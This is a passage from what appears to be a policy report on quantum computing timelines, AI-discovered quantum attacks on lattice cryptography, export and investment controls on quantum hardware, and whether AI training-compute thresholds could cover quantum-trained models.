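| IonQ | Trapped ions | 2 million physical qubits in 2030 | 2025 |
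| QuEra | Neutral atoms | 100 logical qubits in 2026 | 2024 |
| PsiQuantum | Photonic | About a million physical qubits by the end of 2027 | 2024 |

Even if IBM keeps to its plan, its 2029 machine will have only about one-seventh of the logical qubits and gates that Gidney's method needs. The 2033 machine would be just large enough. IBM kept an earlier promise, made in 2020, to deliver a chip with more than 1,000 qubits in 2023. But that target was for the number of physical qubits, which has been easier to raise than their quality.

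Proctor and colleagues extrapolated past trends in their own measure. Scores for machines without error correction have doubled about every 1.4 years at Quantinuum and every 2.1 years at IBM. At those rates, such machines would not be able to break RSA-2048 until between 2050 and 2070. Proctor and colleagues don't expect the trends to last that long, because a machine without error correction can run only about half as many gates as it runs on average between errors. Further progress would have to come from logical qubits, whose error rates fall exponentially as error-correcting codes grow. The history of physical qubits is therefore of little use for predicting the date, and there is hardly any history of logical qubits to extrapolate from.

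### Fewer qubits for breaking RSA

The requirements have also been falling. In 2019 Gidney and Martin Ekerå estimated that factoring RSA-2048 would take 20 million physical qubits and eight hours. In 2025 Gidney estimated that it would take fewer than a million qubits and less than a week. Both estimates assume that one gate in a thousand fails and that a round of error checking takes a microsecond, so the reduction in qubits comes entirely from better methods. Gidney used approximate arithmetic that needs fewer logical qubits, packed idle logical qubits more densely, and used fewer resources to make the special states for Toffoli gates.

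Designs published in 2026 need even fewer qubits because they connect distant ones, which Google's and IBM's current chips can't do directly. The company Iceberg Quantum estimated that breaking RSA-2048 would take fewer than 100,000 qubits. A team from Caltech and Oratomic described a neutral-atom machine that could attack some of today's encryption with as few as 10,000 atoms, but much more slowly.

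These savings would make any fault-tolerant machine cheaper, but they don't bring faster training much closer. Gundlach and colleagues found that running time limits most quantum algorithms for deep learning long before the number of qubits does.

### Surveys and forecasts

The best-known survey is the *Quantum Threat Timeline* report, which Michele Mosca and Marco Piani have produced for the Global Risk Institute since 2019. They ask specialists how likely someone is to build, within a given number of years, a quantum computer that can factor a 2,048-bit RSA number in 24 hours. For the December 2024 edition they asked 32 people. Respondents choose from ranges such as 5% to 30%, so the report averages the bottoms and tops of the ranges separately. For a machine within ten years, these averages were 19% and 34%, up from 17% and 31% a year earlier. The survey came before Gidney's lower estimate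 and the results from Helios. Most respondents work in the field, so they know it well but may also have a reason to be optimistic.

Forecasting platforms give similar dates. In August 2025 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, cited a forecast on the website Metaculus for when quantum computers will break modern cryptography. The median date was 2040, with about a 20% chance of it happening before the end of 2030.

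Jaime Sevilla and Jess Riedel made a statistical forecast in 2020 using data on existing machines. They combined the number of qubits and the error rate into one index, and assumed that both would keep improving exponentially. They gave less than a 5% chance to a proof of concept for fault-tolerant superconducting computing before 2026, and less than 5% to a machine able to factor RSA-2048 before 2039. Google's 2024 logical qubit came close to the first milestone, though it stored information rather than computing with it. The second forecast depended on the factoring methods of the time. If the number of qubits doubles every one to two years, a twentyfold cut in the number required would bring the 2039 date forward by roughly four to nine years, to between 2030 and 2035.

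All these forecasts are about codebreaking or fault tolerance. No comparable survey covers when quantum computers will make a difference to machine learning, perhaps because there is no agreed test for this.

### Predictions that have come due

Around 2019 the Wall Street Journal reported forecasts that quantum computing could significantly improve AI within about five years, according to Inside Quantum Technology's summary, *Quantum Computing Forecast to Improve AI Systems Within Five Years*. Peter Chapman, then the head of IonQ, said a quantum computer could soon produce digital assistants that fully understand their conversations with customers. The article also quoted managers at Microsoft and IBM, so all three people named in the summary worked for companies developing quantum computers. Large language models made assistants of roughly that kind possible within five years, but they were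 trained entirely on classical chips.

In 2021 the consultancy BCG overestimated how soon noisy quantum machines without error correction would become valuable, and underestimated how fast error correction would advance. Bobier, Langione and colleagues revised the firm's forecast in 2024. They estimated that noisy machines would be worth $100 million to $500 million a year until 2030, much less than before, because gates had remained too inaccurate and AI had started to solve scientific problems that had seemed to need a quantum computer. In 2021 most experts had expected error correction to arrive after 2030, and some had thought it would never work.

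BCG still forecasts that quantum computing will create $450 billion to $850 billion of economic value by 2040, and that full-scale fault tolerance will arrive after that year. Its near-term forecast failed, which is a reason to be careful with the long-term one, because both rely on many of the same assumptions about where quantum computers will beat classical ones.

Recent forecasts are more optimistic. The Jerusalem Post's *Bank of America strategist* reports that the bank now expects widely used encryption to be broken by 2030, earlier than it had forecast. The bank expects about $15 billion in annual industry revenue by the end of the decade, whereas BCG expected $1 billion to $2 billion by 2030. The article gives no probability for the 2030 date, and IBM's roadmap does not include a large enough machine until 2033.

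### The pace of AI

AI is improving much faster than quantum hardware. In November 2026, the evaluation organisation METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* that AI time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. Public models now have time horizons of up to 27 hours.

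At that rate, the time horizon would double ten more times in three years, to about 28,000 hours, or 14 years of full-time work. That would be at the end of 2029, when several makers hope to have their first fault-tolerant machines. METR's tasks are mostly about software, and the trend could slow. But even at a quarter of the present rate, the horizon would grow more than fiftyfold by the end of 2033.

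Quantum computers can speed up the arrival of advanced AI only if they help AI developers before it arrives, which looks unlikely on these trends. It would become more plausible if AI progress stalled on a problem that quantum computers could solve, such as a shortage of accurate data about materials for better chips. Otherwise, quantum computers would mostly affect AI systems that are already very capable, and those systems might also design the quantum computers.

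### AI as a tool for quantum research

AI already helps with some of this work. Lavasani and colleagues tested two neural networks as decoders for error correction. They trained the networks only on data from a software model of Helios, then applied them to the real machine. In 21,600 runs with a medium-sized code, one network left 37 failures and the other left 29, compared with 17 for Tesseract, a very accurate conventional decoder that is generally too slow to use during a computation. In 29,000 runs with the largest code, the networks left three and five failures, and Tesseract left three.

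The networks were about ten times faster than Helios requires. But a second conventional decoder was also fast enough and about as accurate as Tesseract, so the experiment doesn't show that ion machines need AI for decoding. Superconducting machines would benefit more from a better decoder, but they also require a much faster one. The networks took a few hundred microseconds per round, and a superconducting chip finishes a round in about one microsecond.

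AI can also shorten circuits. In 2024 Google DeepMind presented AlphaTensor-Quantum, which looks for ways to rewrite a circuit with fewer T gates, one of the most resource-intensive operations on an error-corrected machine. For some arithmetic circuits it matched the best human designs.

In theoretical research, AI has gone from assisting to finding results itself in little more than a year. The Quantum Insider's *GPT-5 Serves as Research Assistant* describes how, in September 2025, GPT-5 suggested a key step in a proof by Aaronson and Freek Witteveen about quantum proof systems. Several of its first attempts were wrong. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* reported that researchers using Claude Mythos Preview had significantly weakened HAWK, a digital signature scheme intended to resist quantum computers. The proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture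 followed in November, and a new quantum algorithm followed later that month.

### A quantum algorithm for structured lattices

RSA and the other main public-key encryption schemes will fail once someone can run Shor's algorithm on full-size keys. Their replacements mostly rely on lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. One of the underlying problems, called learning with errors, is to recover secret numbers from published equations that are slightly wrong. For example, if the secret numbers are 3 and 5, then 2 × 3 + 7 × 5 is 41, which leaves a remainder of 7 when divided by 17, but the published equation gives the remainder as 8.

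School algebra would be enough to find the secret if the equations were exact. When they contain small errors, combining them makes the errors build up until they hide the answer. Recovering the secret then amounts to finding the grid point closest to a given point. Nobody knows an efficient way to do this with hundreds of unknowns, even on a quantum computer.

The published coefficients take up a lot of space, so practical schemes use square blocks of coefficients in which every row is a shifted copy of the row above, with some signs changed. A block with 256 rows then needs only 256 numbers instead of 65,536. The size of a block is the degree n, and the number of blocks along one side of the whole table is the rank k. Two standards from the US agency NIST use this pattern, ML-KEM for exchanging keys and ML-DSA for digital signatures. Cryptographers knew that attackers might be able to exploit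 the pattern, but the most practical attacks ignored it.

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published a quantum algorithm that exploits the pattern. According to *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* (Otto, 2026), an unreleased Claude model found the algorithm. Two weeks before publication, the company had shown the results to a group of cryptographers. One of them posted a scrambled version of the title of Anthropic's paper, and a reader used two AI models to guess the original before the paper came out.

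Earlier claims of this kind had failed. In April 2024, for instance, Yilei Chen announced a fast quantum algorithm for lattice problems, but other researchers found a fatal error within days. The Record reported in December 2026 that the new proofs came with a computer check in Lean (*AI "encryption-breaking" discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*).

The algorithm is quasi-polynomial, meaning its running time grows faster than any polynomial but slower than an exponential. For a fixed rank, the running time is about n^(c·log₂n), where c is a constant. Doubling n squares the work of an exponential attack. With the new algorithm, if c = 1, doubling n from 256 to 512 raises the work from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2⁸¹.

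With c = 1 the smaller of these might be practical, but the real constant is much larger. The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a new panel of 21 experts according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), published its view on the same day. In its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), CIRG estimates that the attack would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations, even against the smallest versions of the two standards and with assumptions that favour the attacker. The panel calls this scale "galactic". In the simple formula, it corresponds to a c of about 16 or more. The best earlier attacks need far fewer operations and are still far beyond practical reach.

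The ML-KEM and ML-DSA standards also add security by raising the rank k while keeping n at 256. The algorithm scales poorly with k because the exponent in its running time contains a polynomial in k. *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms* (Tsai, 2026) quotes Aaronson as saying that the effect on encryption could depend strongly on whether someone can improve that part of the running time.

### How cryptographers and NIST responded

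Before the paper came out, Aaronson wrote in *Now It Can Be Told* (2026) that the structured problems could no longer be considered hard for quantum computers. Years earlier, he had asked why NIST didn't accept larger keys in exchange for lattices without the pattern. He saw no imminent danger, but warned that constants "can be and very often are improved". The CIRG also thinks it reasonable to expect a better version of the attack soon, and says the open question is whether improvements will make the actual standards easier to break.

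Others were calmer. Ryan (2026), writing for the security company Trail of Bits in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, advised users of the standards to do nothing for now, since changing keys hastily could itself cause a security failure. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda (2026) argued that if the AI companies are attacking ML-KEM and ML-DSA and this is the best they have found, that should raise confidence in both. But the companies' models are improving quickly, so their failure to find a better attack in 2026 is only limited evidence about what they might find in 2028.

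Anthropic said the result lowered its long-term confidence in structured lattices. It found no better classical attack on the main lattice schemes, and no better quantum attack on the unstructured ones. Some of its other results strengthen the case for unstructured lattices.

On 3 December NIST (2026) said it had assessed the research and "remains confident" in its standards. It urged organisations to speed up their move to the new encryption, and called it "both prudent and urgent" to re-evaluate existing projections given what AI tools can now do. The CIRG also recommends continuing the move, because breaking the older schemes would take a far smaller quantum computer than the new attack requires.

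### How AI could bring the dates forward or push them back

In 2024 Bobier and colleagues wrote that most of the significant quantum algorithms dated from the 1980s to the 2010s and that little had happened since. An AI model has now found one for a problem that specialists had studied for years because much encryption depended on it. Quantum algorithms for machine learning have received far less scrutiny. If AI found a large speed-up that needed little data and no QRAM, the cost estimates for training would immediately be out of date, because they are all based on current algorithms. Better decoders and codes could also make the hardware available sooner.

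The lattice algorithm also shows that such discoveries can have little practical value. Its running time grows far more slowly than that of earlier attacks, but it is useless at any problem size people use. A new training algorithm could have the same limitation.

AI also improves the classical methods that quantum computers have to beat. The CIRG mentions slightly faster classical attacks on structured lattices, which build on OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a long-standing conjecture about how slow classical algorithms for certain logic problems must be. Neural networks for chemistry are improving too, and every gain in the efficiency of ordinary AI training makes it harder for quantum computers to outperform classical ones.

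AI might make it less important for codebreaking when quantum computers arrive. On 2 December 2026, US security agencies said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use" (Matishak and Martin 2026, *Feds*). The agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat and did not name the systems. Valsorda infers from the accompanying advice that elliptic curves with 256-bit keys, which protect much of the web, are probably broken or much weaker than people thought. If he is right, some current encryption may fail before any quantum computer is large enough to attack it.

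A new algorithm can change a forecast within a day, but it still needs a machine to run on. Even an ideal quantum training method found in 2027 would have to wait for machines that can perform thousands or millions of reliable operations on many logical qubits, which most makers promise for 2029 at the earliest. A better classical method could run on existing chips immediately.

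## Rules that already cover quantum hardware

Governments began restricting exports of quantum computers years before one could break a code or train a useful AI model. Since 2023 the United States, Britain, Canada, Japan and the EU have all begun requiring licences to export quantum hardware, so separate oversight already exists in a limited form. These rules are meant to keep the hardware from rival countries, above all China, and place almost no duties on companies that run quantum computers at home.

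### Qubit numbers and error rates

The main US rule took effect on 6 September 2024. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2024), an agency of the Commerce Department, added quantum computers to its list of goods that need an export licence, in an entry called 4A906. The official text on govinfo, the US government's publishing site, pairs the number of physical qubits with the average error rate of the controlled-NOT gate, which flips one qubit if another is 1:

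| Physical qubits | Needs a licence if the error rate is at most | Average gates per error at that limit |
|---|---|---|
| 34–99 | 0.01% | 10,000 |
| 100–199 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 200–349 | 0.2% | 500 |
| 350–499 | 0.3% | 333 |
| 500–699 | 0.4% | 250 |
| 700–1,099 | 0.5% | 200 |
| 1,100–1,999 | 0.6% | 167 |
| 2,000 or more | any error rate | – |

Under the entry, a qubit counts only if the operator can prepare, manipulate and read it, and the machine can carry out a two-qubit gate between it and any other working qubit, directly or through intermediate steps. The entry excludes annealers, which solve optimisation problems by letting a quantum system settle into a low-energy state. D-Wave sells annealers with more than 4,000 qubits.

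The agency says it uses two criteria because the number of qubits reflects progress in building the parts and making them work together, while the error rate reflects the quality of the qubits. A limit on the number of qubits alone would miss a small machine with excellent gates, which may be easier to enlarge than a big one with poor gates. A big machine can tolerate more errors and still correct them, so the error limit rises with size. According to the agency, the tolerable error rate levels off at about 1% for machines with around 2,000 qubits. This rate is also roughly the threshold of the surface code.

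The table therefore measures how advanced the engineering is, not how much the machine can compute. A classical computer can still simulate 34 qubits exactly. The table also leaves out speed, although estimates of the resources needed for machine learning depend heavily on it. It would treat Google's Willow chip and Quantinuum's far slower Helios alike if they had the same number of qubits and error rate.

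### Parts, software and know-how

The rule also covers qubit chips, control devices and measuring devices designed for the computers in the table. Separate entries apply to equipment and materials that developers need to build larger machines. Temperatures here are in kelvin (K), or degrees above absolute zero:

| Item | What needs a licence | The agency's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Cooling systems | At least 600 microwatts of cooling power at 0.1 K or below, for more than 48 hours | Developers of larger quantum computers usually need the most powerful systems |
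| Control chips | Standard-type (CMOS) chips designed to work at 4.5 K or below | Placing the electronics near the qubits reduces cabling and delays |
| Amplifiers | Very low-noise microwave amplifiers that work below 1 K | Signals from the qubits are very weak |
| Wafer probers | Certain machines that test chips at very low temperatures | Faster testing speeds up development |
| Silicon and germanium | Material enriched in certain isotopes | Some qubits need atoms whose nuclei have no spin |

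The agency concedes that the cooling limit is imprecise, because basic research and computer development sometimes use the same systems.

Exporters also need a licence for software specially designed to develop or produce the listed chips and control devices, and for the know-how to make them. These entries don't cover programs that run on a finished quantum computer, such as learning algorithms. US export law also generally exempts published research, including algorithms in the scientific literature.

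### Allied countries and foreign staff

The licence requirement applies to exports to every country, but the agency normally approves applications for a group of mostly allied countries and refuses them for a group that includes China and Russia. It decides other applications case by case, based on the risk that the export would strengthen the armed forces of a country in the second group or destabilise the buyer's region.

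An exemption called Implemented Export Controls removes the need for a licence if the destination country has adopted equivalent controls on the same item. The agency lists eligible countries on its website and can add more as governments pass matching rules. This gives allies a reason to adopt such controls, since their companies can then buy American components without waiting for a licence.

US law also treats sharing controlled know-how with a foreign national inside the United States as an export to that person's country. For quantum technology, the agency exempted nationals of most countries from this rule. It gave everyone else, including Chinese and Russian citizens, standing permission unless they are on a US blacklist. Employers must report each year on the people who use this permission and tell the agency within 30 days if one of them leaves.

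The agency gave a narrower permission for know-how on making an advanced type of transistor, covering only staff who already had jobs by the day the rule took effect. It said the difference was due to a shortage of quantum specialists. Temporary residents earn more than half of the quantum-related degrees that US universities award, and the agency wrote that requiring licences for staff from the restricted countries "would be devastating" to progress in the field. It may still withdraw the quantum permission, and it asked companies how that would affect them.

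The thresholds appear to have stayed the same since 2024. The agency corrected errors in the rule that December, according to AI Analytics (2024), and a later copy of the entry, Base's *ECCN 4A906*, lists the same thresholds.

### Does Helios need a licence?

Quantinuum has announced plans to install a Helios in Singapore, so whether the machine needs an export licence is a practical matter.

Helios has 98 physical qubits, which puts it in the first row of the table. Hardware in that row needs a licence only if its controlled-NOT error rate is 0.01% or less. Quantinuum's published average error rate for Helios's two-qubit gates is 0.079%. The native gate differs slightly from a controlled-NOT, but a few very accurate single-qubit operations convert one into the other. The error rate is about eight times the limit, so Helios doesn't need a licence under this entry.

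Two more qubits of the same quality would bring the machine under the controls, though they would hardly change what it can do. With 100 qubits, it would fall in the second row, where the limit is 0.1%, and its error rate of 0.079% is below that. The agency would then review a sale to Singapore case by case, unless Singapore had adopted matching controls.

The result covers only entry 4A906. Other entries might apply to individual parts, and a sale to a blacklisted buyer or an embargoed country could need a licence anyway.

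Google's Willow and IBM Boston also seem to fall outside the entry. Willow has 105 qubits, but its two-qubit error rate is around 0.3%. IBM reported in 2025 that 57 of the 176 connections in its newest 156-qubit design had error rates below 0.1%, so the average is almost certainly above the limit. Most fault-tolerant machines companies have announced for 2029 and later would need a licence whatever their error rates, because they will have thousands of physical qubits.

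### National controls outside the Wassenaar Arrangement

Western countries usually agree on such controls through the Wassenaar Arrangement, in which 42 states, including Russia but not China, maintain common lists of weapons and of civilian goods with military uses. Every member must agree before an item is added, and Russia has blocked most additions since its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022.

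A group of states therefore agreed on the quantum limits among themselves, and each put them into national law. Spain acted first, in 2023. France and Britain followed in the spring of 2024, Canada in July and Japan in September. The US Bureau of Industry and Security says its rule came out of extensive discussions with international partners, and that the United States will seek to add the items to the multilateral list. In November 2025 the EU added quantum computers and related equipment to its common list of controlled goods, so exporters in all member states now face the same requirement.

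The negotiations were not public, and the matching numbers at first puzzled researchers. PC Gamer's *Multiple governments around the world have secretly agreed to restrict the export* repeats New Scientist's finding that Britain would not explain its limits. The article argues that existing machines are so far from breaking encryption that there is "no logical reason to limit their export". That argument is fair for finished machines, which will soon be obsolete, but weaker for components and know-how, because a government cannot take back what a rival has learned from them.

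This informal method gets around Russia's veto, but the controls work only as long as every important supplier takes part. The best cooling systems have come mainly from Finland and Britain, for example, so the United States alone could not have cut off China's supply.

### China's controls and response

China's own export controls focus more on secure communication than on computing. Its list of restricted encryption products has included quantum cryptography equipment since 2021. It also requires licences to export germanium, a metal with many uses, including in some types of qubit. In October 2026 the Ministry of Commerce announced that exporters of 40 more products would have to register before exporting them. Law360's *China Tightens Export Controls On AI, Biotech Technologies* lists AI, biotechnology and solar power as the sectors affected, but not quantum technology.

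When Japan announced its plans in April 2024, the Chinese ministry objected that they would harm normal trade between companies. A few weeks later, the United States added 22 Chinese organisations, including leading research institutes, to its trade blacklist for their role in quantum technology. American suppliers need a licence to send these organisations almost anything, so the blacklist restricts the organisations much more than the qubit table does.

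### Limits on investment

The United States also restricts American investment in Chinese quantum companies. A Treasury rule in force since January 2025 covers advanced chips, quantum technology and AI. Americans may not buy a stake in, or form a joint venture with, a Chinese company that develops quantum computers or makes critical components such as very-low-temperature refrigerators. The rule also covers certain quantum sensors and networks, including networks that link quantum computers to make them more powerful. It exempts most purchases of publicly traded shares.

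The rule bans investment in AI systems that are meant for military, intelligence or surveillance use, or that took more than a stated amount of computation to train. Investment in smaller systems may only need to be reported. For quantum computers, the ban applies regardless of purpose or number of qubits. An American fund could therefore be free to invest in a Chinese company developing a modest AI model but not in one developing a ten-qubit quantum computer.

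In December 2025 Congress put the programme into law, extended it to several other countries, including Russia and Iran, and added supercomputers and hypersonic weapons. It gave the Treasury until March 2027 to write the new regulations.

A government committee also reviews foreign investment in American companies. The Bureau of Industry and Security notes that its export list helps define the "critical technologies" the committee considers. A Chinese fund that wants a stake in an American maker of qubit chips may therefore need the committee's clearance.

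### The EU's proposed Quantum Act

The European Commission proposed a Quantum Act on 25 November 2026. *Commission proposes Quantum Act and new Sovereign Tech Equity Fund* lists the Act's aims as excellent research, wider use of quantum technology, and secure systems and supplies. The Act would coordinate EU and national programmes and prepares the way for a fund that would buy shares in quantum companies and other strategic technology firms.

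The proposed Quantum Act sets no fixed budget, and its funding will depend on the EU's next long-term budget, according to Xinhua's *EU proposes Quantum Act to boost quantum technology industry* (2026). The Act would not by itself provide the €50 billion in the headline of Euronews' *EU unveils €50 billion quantum industry investment plans* (2026). The EU and its member states had invested more than €11 billion in the five years before mid-2025.

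Under the security provisions, the EU would identify critical suppliers and components, reduce its dependence on other countries, and coordinate the move to encryption that resists quantum computers. Stanciuc (2026), in *What the EU Quantum Act changes for quantum companies?*, reports that the proposal would also bar companies under non-EU control from public quantum contracts. That could affect American suppliers as well as Chinese ones.

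The Commission's announcement mentions no duty for operators to register their machines, report what they compute or admit inspectors. The Act was never likely to resemble the EU's AI Act in this respect. Before the proposal came out, the European Parliament's *Quantum Act* listed treaty articles on industry and research as the Act's expected legal basis, whereas the AI Act rests mainly on the EU's power to set common rules for its internal market.

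AI did influence the politics of the proposal, because it was seen as an opportunity the EU had missed. *Tech-Souveränität* (Kettemann, Gasser and colleagues, 2026), a summary of expert reactions, explains that quantum technology could become as important as AI is today, and that this time the EU wants to be well placed early. The European Parliament and the member states' governments still have to approve the Act and may change it considerably.

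### What the controls have achieved so far

There is little good evidence on the effects of the export controls. In its 2024 rule, the US agency expected exporters to make about 800 additional submissions for all the goods it covered, including chipmaking tools and metal 3D printers. At the agency's figure of half an hour per licence application, that would be about 400 hours of paperwork. The estimate doesn't include the months a laboratory might wait for a refrigerator, or sales lost to competitors.

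In October 2026 the European Quantum Industry Consortium (QuIC) asked the EU to speed up export licensing and to add South Korea to a general authorisation that lets companies export to certain friendly countries without individual licences. Ivezic (2026) notes in *Quantum Export Controls* that the group's paper has no data on how long licences take. Without such data, nobody can tell whether the delays are a serious burden or mostly an annoyance.

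The effect on research is just as hard to measure. The permission for foreign staff was meant to prevent the worst damage, but there is no public count of specialists who have left or stayed away because of the reporting rules. Immigration policy affects the same people, and the agency mentioned visa uncertainty as a reason jobs abroad were becoming more attractive.

The controls have not stopped China from building better machines. In March 2025 a team led by the University of Science and Technology of China published results from Zuchongzhi 3.0, a 105-qubit superconducting processor with a two-qubit error rate of about 0.4%. Its performance is close to Willow's, and its error rate is too high for it to need a licence under the American table. But work on the chip began before most of the controls took effect, so it is weak evidence of whether China can keep up with larger machines.

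Chinese organisations now also make the refrigerators they used to buy from Europe. The controls guarantee them customers, which could speed up China's move to self-reliance, as critics of export controls often warn. But the Chinese Academy of Sciences had already cooled its own refrigerator to about 0.01 K in 2021, and the government was promoting domestic suppliers long before 2024, so the controls may have accelerated an effort that had already begun. A proper test would compare the price, reliability and cooling power of Chinese equipment with what laboratories could have imported, and no such comparison is public.

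### Code-breaking, weapons and industry, but not machine learning

American officials have given military reasons for restricting quantum technology. When the United States blacklisted several Chinese quantum organisations in 2021, it cited code-breaking, unbreakable encryption and the detection of stealth aircraft and submarines. The 2023 presidential order behind the investment rule mentions code-breaking and more sophisticated weapons. The EU's Quantum Act is mainly about industrial strength and secure supplies.

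None of these texts gives faster machine learning as a reason to control quantum computers. The American export rule also covers advanced transistor technology, and it justifies that control partly by saying that the resulting chips enable "faster and more robust artificial intelligence". For quantum computers, it says only that the listed machines represent a high level of technological sophistication. Officials may have discussed AI, but the omission fits the technical evidence, which gives much stronger grounds for worrying about encryption than about AI training.

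The rules also leave large gaps. An American company can build a quantum computer of any size in the United States without a licence and need not tell the agency what it computes. Governments can check where an exported machine has ended up, but no international body inspects quantum facilities. Members of the Wassenaar Arrangement only exchange information and apply the common lists through their own laws.

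Remote use is probably the most important gap, because most customers rent time on quantum computers over the internet. US export law has generally treated renting out computing time as a service rather than an export. In November 2026 the government began to change this for AI chips. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026) requires exporters to get a licence before shipping advanced chips to foreign data centres that supply large amounts of computing to companies based in China and other restricted countries. The rule's summary covers only semiconductors. If the agency extended this approach to quantum computers, it would apply to machines shipped abroad, but many of the leading American ones are in the United States.

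Chinese machines are also available remotely. Origin Quantum opened its 72-qubit Wukong computer to users around the world in January 2024, four months before the United States blacklisted the company.

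## Whether AI compute rules and inspections could cover quantum machines

Export rules describe quantum computers by their qubits and error rates, but AI rules mostly rely on the amount of arithmetic used in training. The EU's AI Act and most American proposals apply their strictest duties to models whose training took more than a set number of floating-point operations. A model trained mainly on a quantum computer might never reach that threshold, however capable it was. The cost estimates suggest nobody will train such a model soon, so the gap is hypothetical for now. How easily regulators could close it depends on the wording of each law.

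### The EU's threshold

The European Commission's *Article 51* currently sets the threshold at 10²⁵ FLOPs. The law presumes that a general-purpose model above this threshold has "high-impact capabilities", meaning it matches or exceeds the most advanced models, and classifies it as a systemic risk. The developer must then notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce serious risks and report incidents.

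The European Commission's *Article 3* defines a FLOP as any mathematical operation or assignment "involving floating-point numbers", the format in which computers usually store decimals. It doesn't mention quantum computers. A quantum gate probably doesn't count as a FLOP, because it changes amplitudes, which the machine doesn't store as floating-point numbers.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how to estimate the total. One method multiplies the number of graphics processors "or other hardware units" by the seconds of use, the peak FLOPs per second and the share of that peak achieved in practice. For an H100, the Commission assumes a peak of 989 trillion FLOPs per second and a share of 50%, so 640 H100s would reach 10²⁵ FLOPs in a year. The future quantum computer that Hoefler and colleagues imagined,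 with its 10,500 multiplications a second, would take 30 trillion years to perform that many operations.

The classical computers that correct a quantum machine's errors perform ordinary operations, but too few to matter for AI compute rules. If 3,000 processor cores each did ten billion operations a second for a month, the total would be about 8 × 10¹⁹ operations.

Using quantum computers to generate training data raises a different problem. Under the guidelines, developers should generally count all computation that contributed to a model's capabilities, including computation used to generate synthetic data that isn't publicly accessible. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, the computation for all 100 counts. By that principle, the total should include a quantum computer's work calculating molecular energies for a private training set. But the guidelines don't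 include a method for converting that work into FLOPs.

The Commission can also designate a model as a systemic risk because of its capabilities or impact, without relying on the threshold. The criteria in Annex XIII of the Act (artificialintelligenceact.eu) include the number of parameters, the size of the dataset and the amount of computation. Officials may infer the amount of computation from the cost, duration or energy use of the training, which training on a quantum machine would also have. The Commission says it can also consider the number of users or the model's access to tools, and can introduce additional thresholds.

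The EU could therefore apply the strict rules to a quantum-trained model without passing a new law. But it would first have to find out about the model, and a developer below 10²⁵ FLOPs has no simple numerical threshold for deciding when to notify the EU.

### American bills and draft agreements

American definitions are harder to apply to quantum machines. The original version of the US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) covers general-purpose models that took more than 10²⁶ "integer or floating-point operations" to train, including later fine-tuning. The regulator would review this threshold at least every two years but could only raise it. The definition doesn't mention quantum computers and has no alternative test based on capability.

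Integer operations are hard to count on a quantum computer, because it can add whole numbers in superposition. If 50 qubits hold 10¹⁵ different numbers and the machine adds 1 to all of them at once, it has arguably done either one integer operation or 10¹⁵. Counting one would make the threshold unreachable, while counting 10¹⁵ would put small experiments over it.

Other texts are vaguer. A federal draft of June 2026 sets the limit at 10²⁶ "computational operations", largely following recent state laws, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. An earlier Senate bill refers only to "operations" and would let the energy secretary propose a new definition for Congress to approve, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. A quantum gate might well be an operation in this sense. But if each gate counts once,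 the machine IBM plans for 2033 would have to run its largest circuit 10¹⁷ times to reach the limit.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three newer proposals that were before Congress by December 2026, and mentions no quantum provision. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, looks the most adaptable. It would let a federal AI standards centre limit how fast capabilities grow, or limit "inputs to the development of frontier models", which could include time on a quantum computer. The MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model, so what it covers depends on how it defines "advanced".

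Proposals that focus on hardware have the same difficulty. A bill in the US Congress of 2023–24 defined a "covered data center" by a capacity of 10²⁰ integer or floating-point operations a second, roughly that of 100,000 H100s. A draft treaty published in 2025 by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit, would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOPs and require monitoring of clusters more powerful than 16 H100s. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that AI companies log every job in GPU-hours (hours of work on one graphics processor), along with the type of chip. Such a log could list a quantum computer separately, but someone would have to decide how many GPU-hours to count for each hour of its use.

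### Why a gate has no fixed value in FLOPs

The classical work that a quantum gate replaces depends on the algorithm it belongs to. Suppose a machine performs 7 × 10⁹ Toffoli gates, about as many as it takes to factor an RSA-2048 number in ten runs:

| Use of the 7 × 10⁹ gates | Classical operations replaced | Operations per gate |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplying 16-bit numbers | 3.5 × 10⁷ | 0.005 |
| Grover search | about 4 × 10¹⁷ | about 6 × 10⁷ |
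| Factoring RSA-2048 | about 5 × 10³³ | about 7 × 10²³ |

The first row uses Hoefler and colleagues' figure of 200 gates per multiplication. In the second row, each round of the search takes 100 gates, so the machine completes 70 million rounds, enough to search a list of 8 × 10¹⁵ items. A classical computer would check half the items on average, at an assumed 100 operations each. The third row uses the standard estimate that breaking RSA-2048 on a classical computer takes about 2¹¹² operations.

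No single rate for converting gates to FLOPs fits all three. If every gate were converted at the factoring rate, a classroom demonstration with 1,000 gates would count as 7 × 10²⁶ FLOPs and exceed every threshold above. At the multiplication rate, breaking RSA-2048 would count as only 35 million FLOPs, which an H100 can perform in well under a microsecond.

Regulators could instead calculate how many operations a classical computer would need for each job, but that number depends on which classical method they choose. Simulating the factoring circuit by tracking all the amplitudes of its 1,399 qubits would take more than 10⁴²¹ operations, compared with 5 × 10³³ for the best classical factoring method. The number can also drop suddenly when someone finds a faster classical method, as Tang did for the quantum recommendation algorithm. A model could then fall below a legal threshold without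 becoming any less capable.

### What a rule could measure instead

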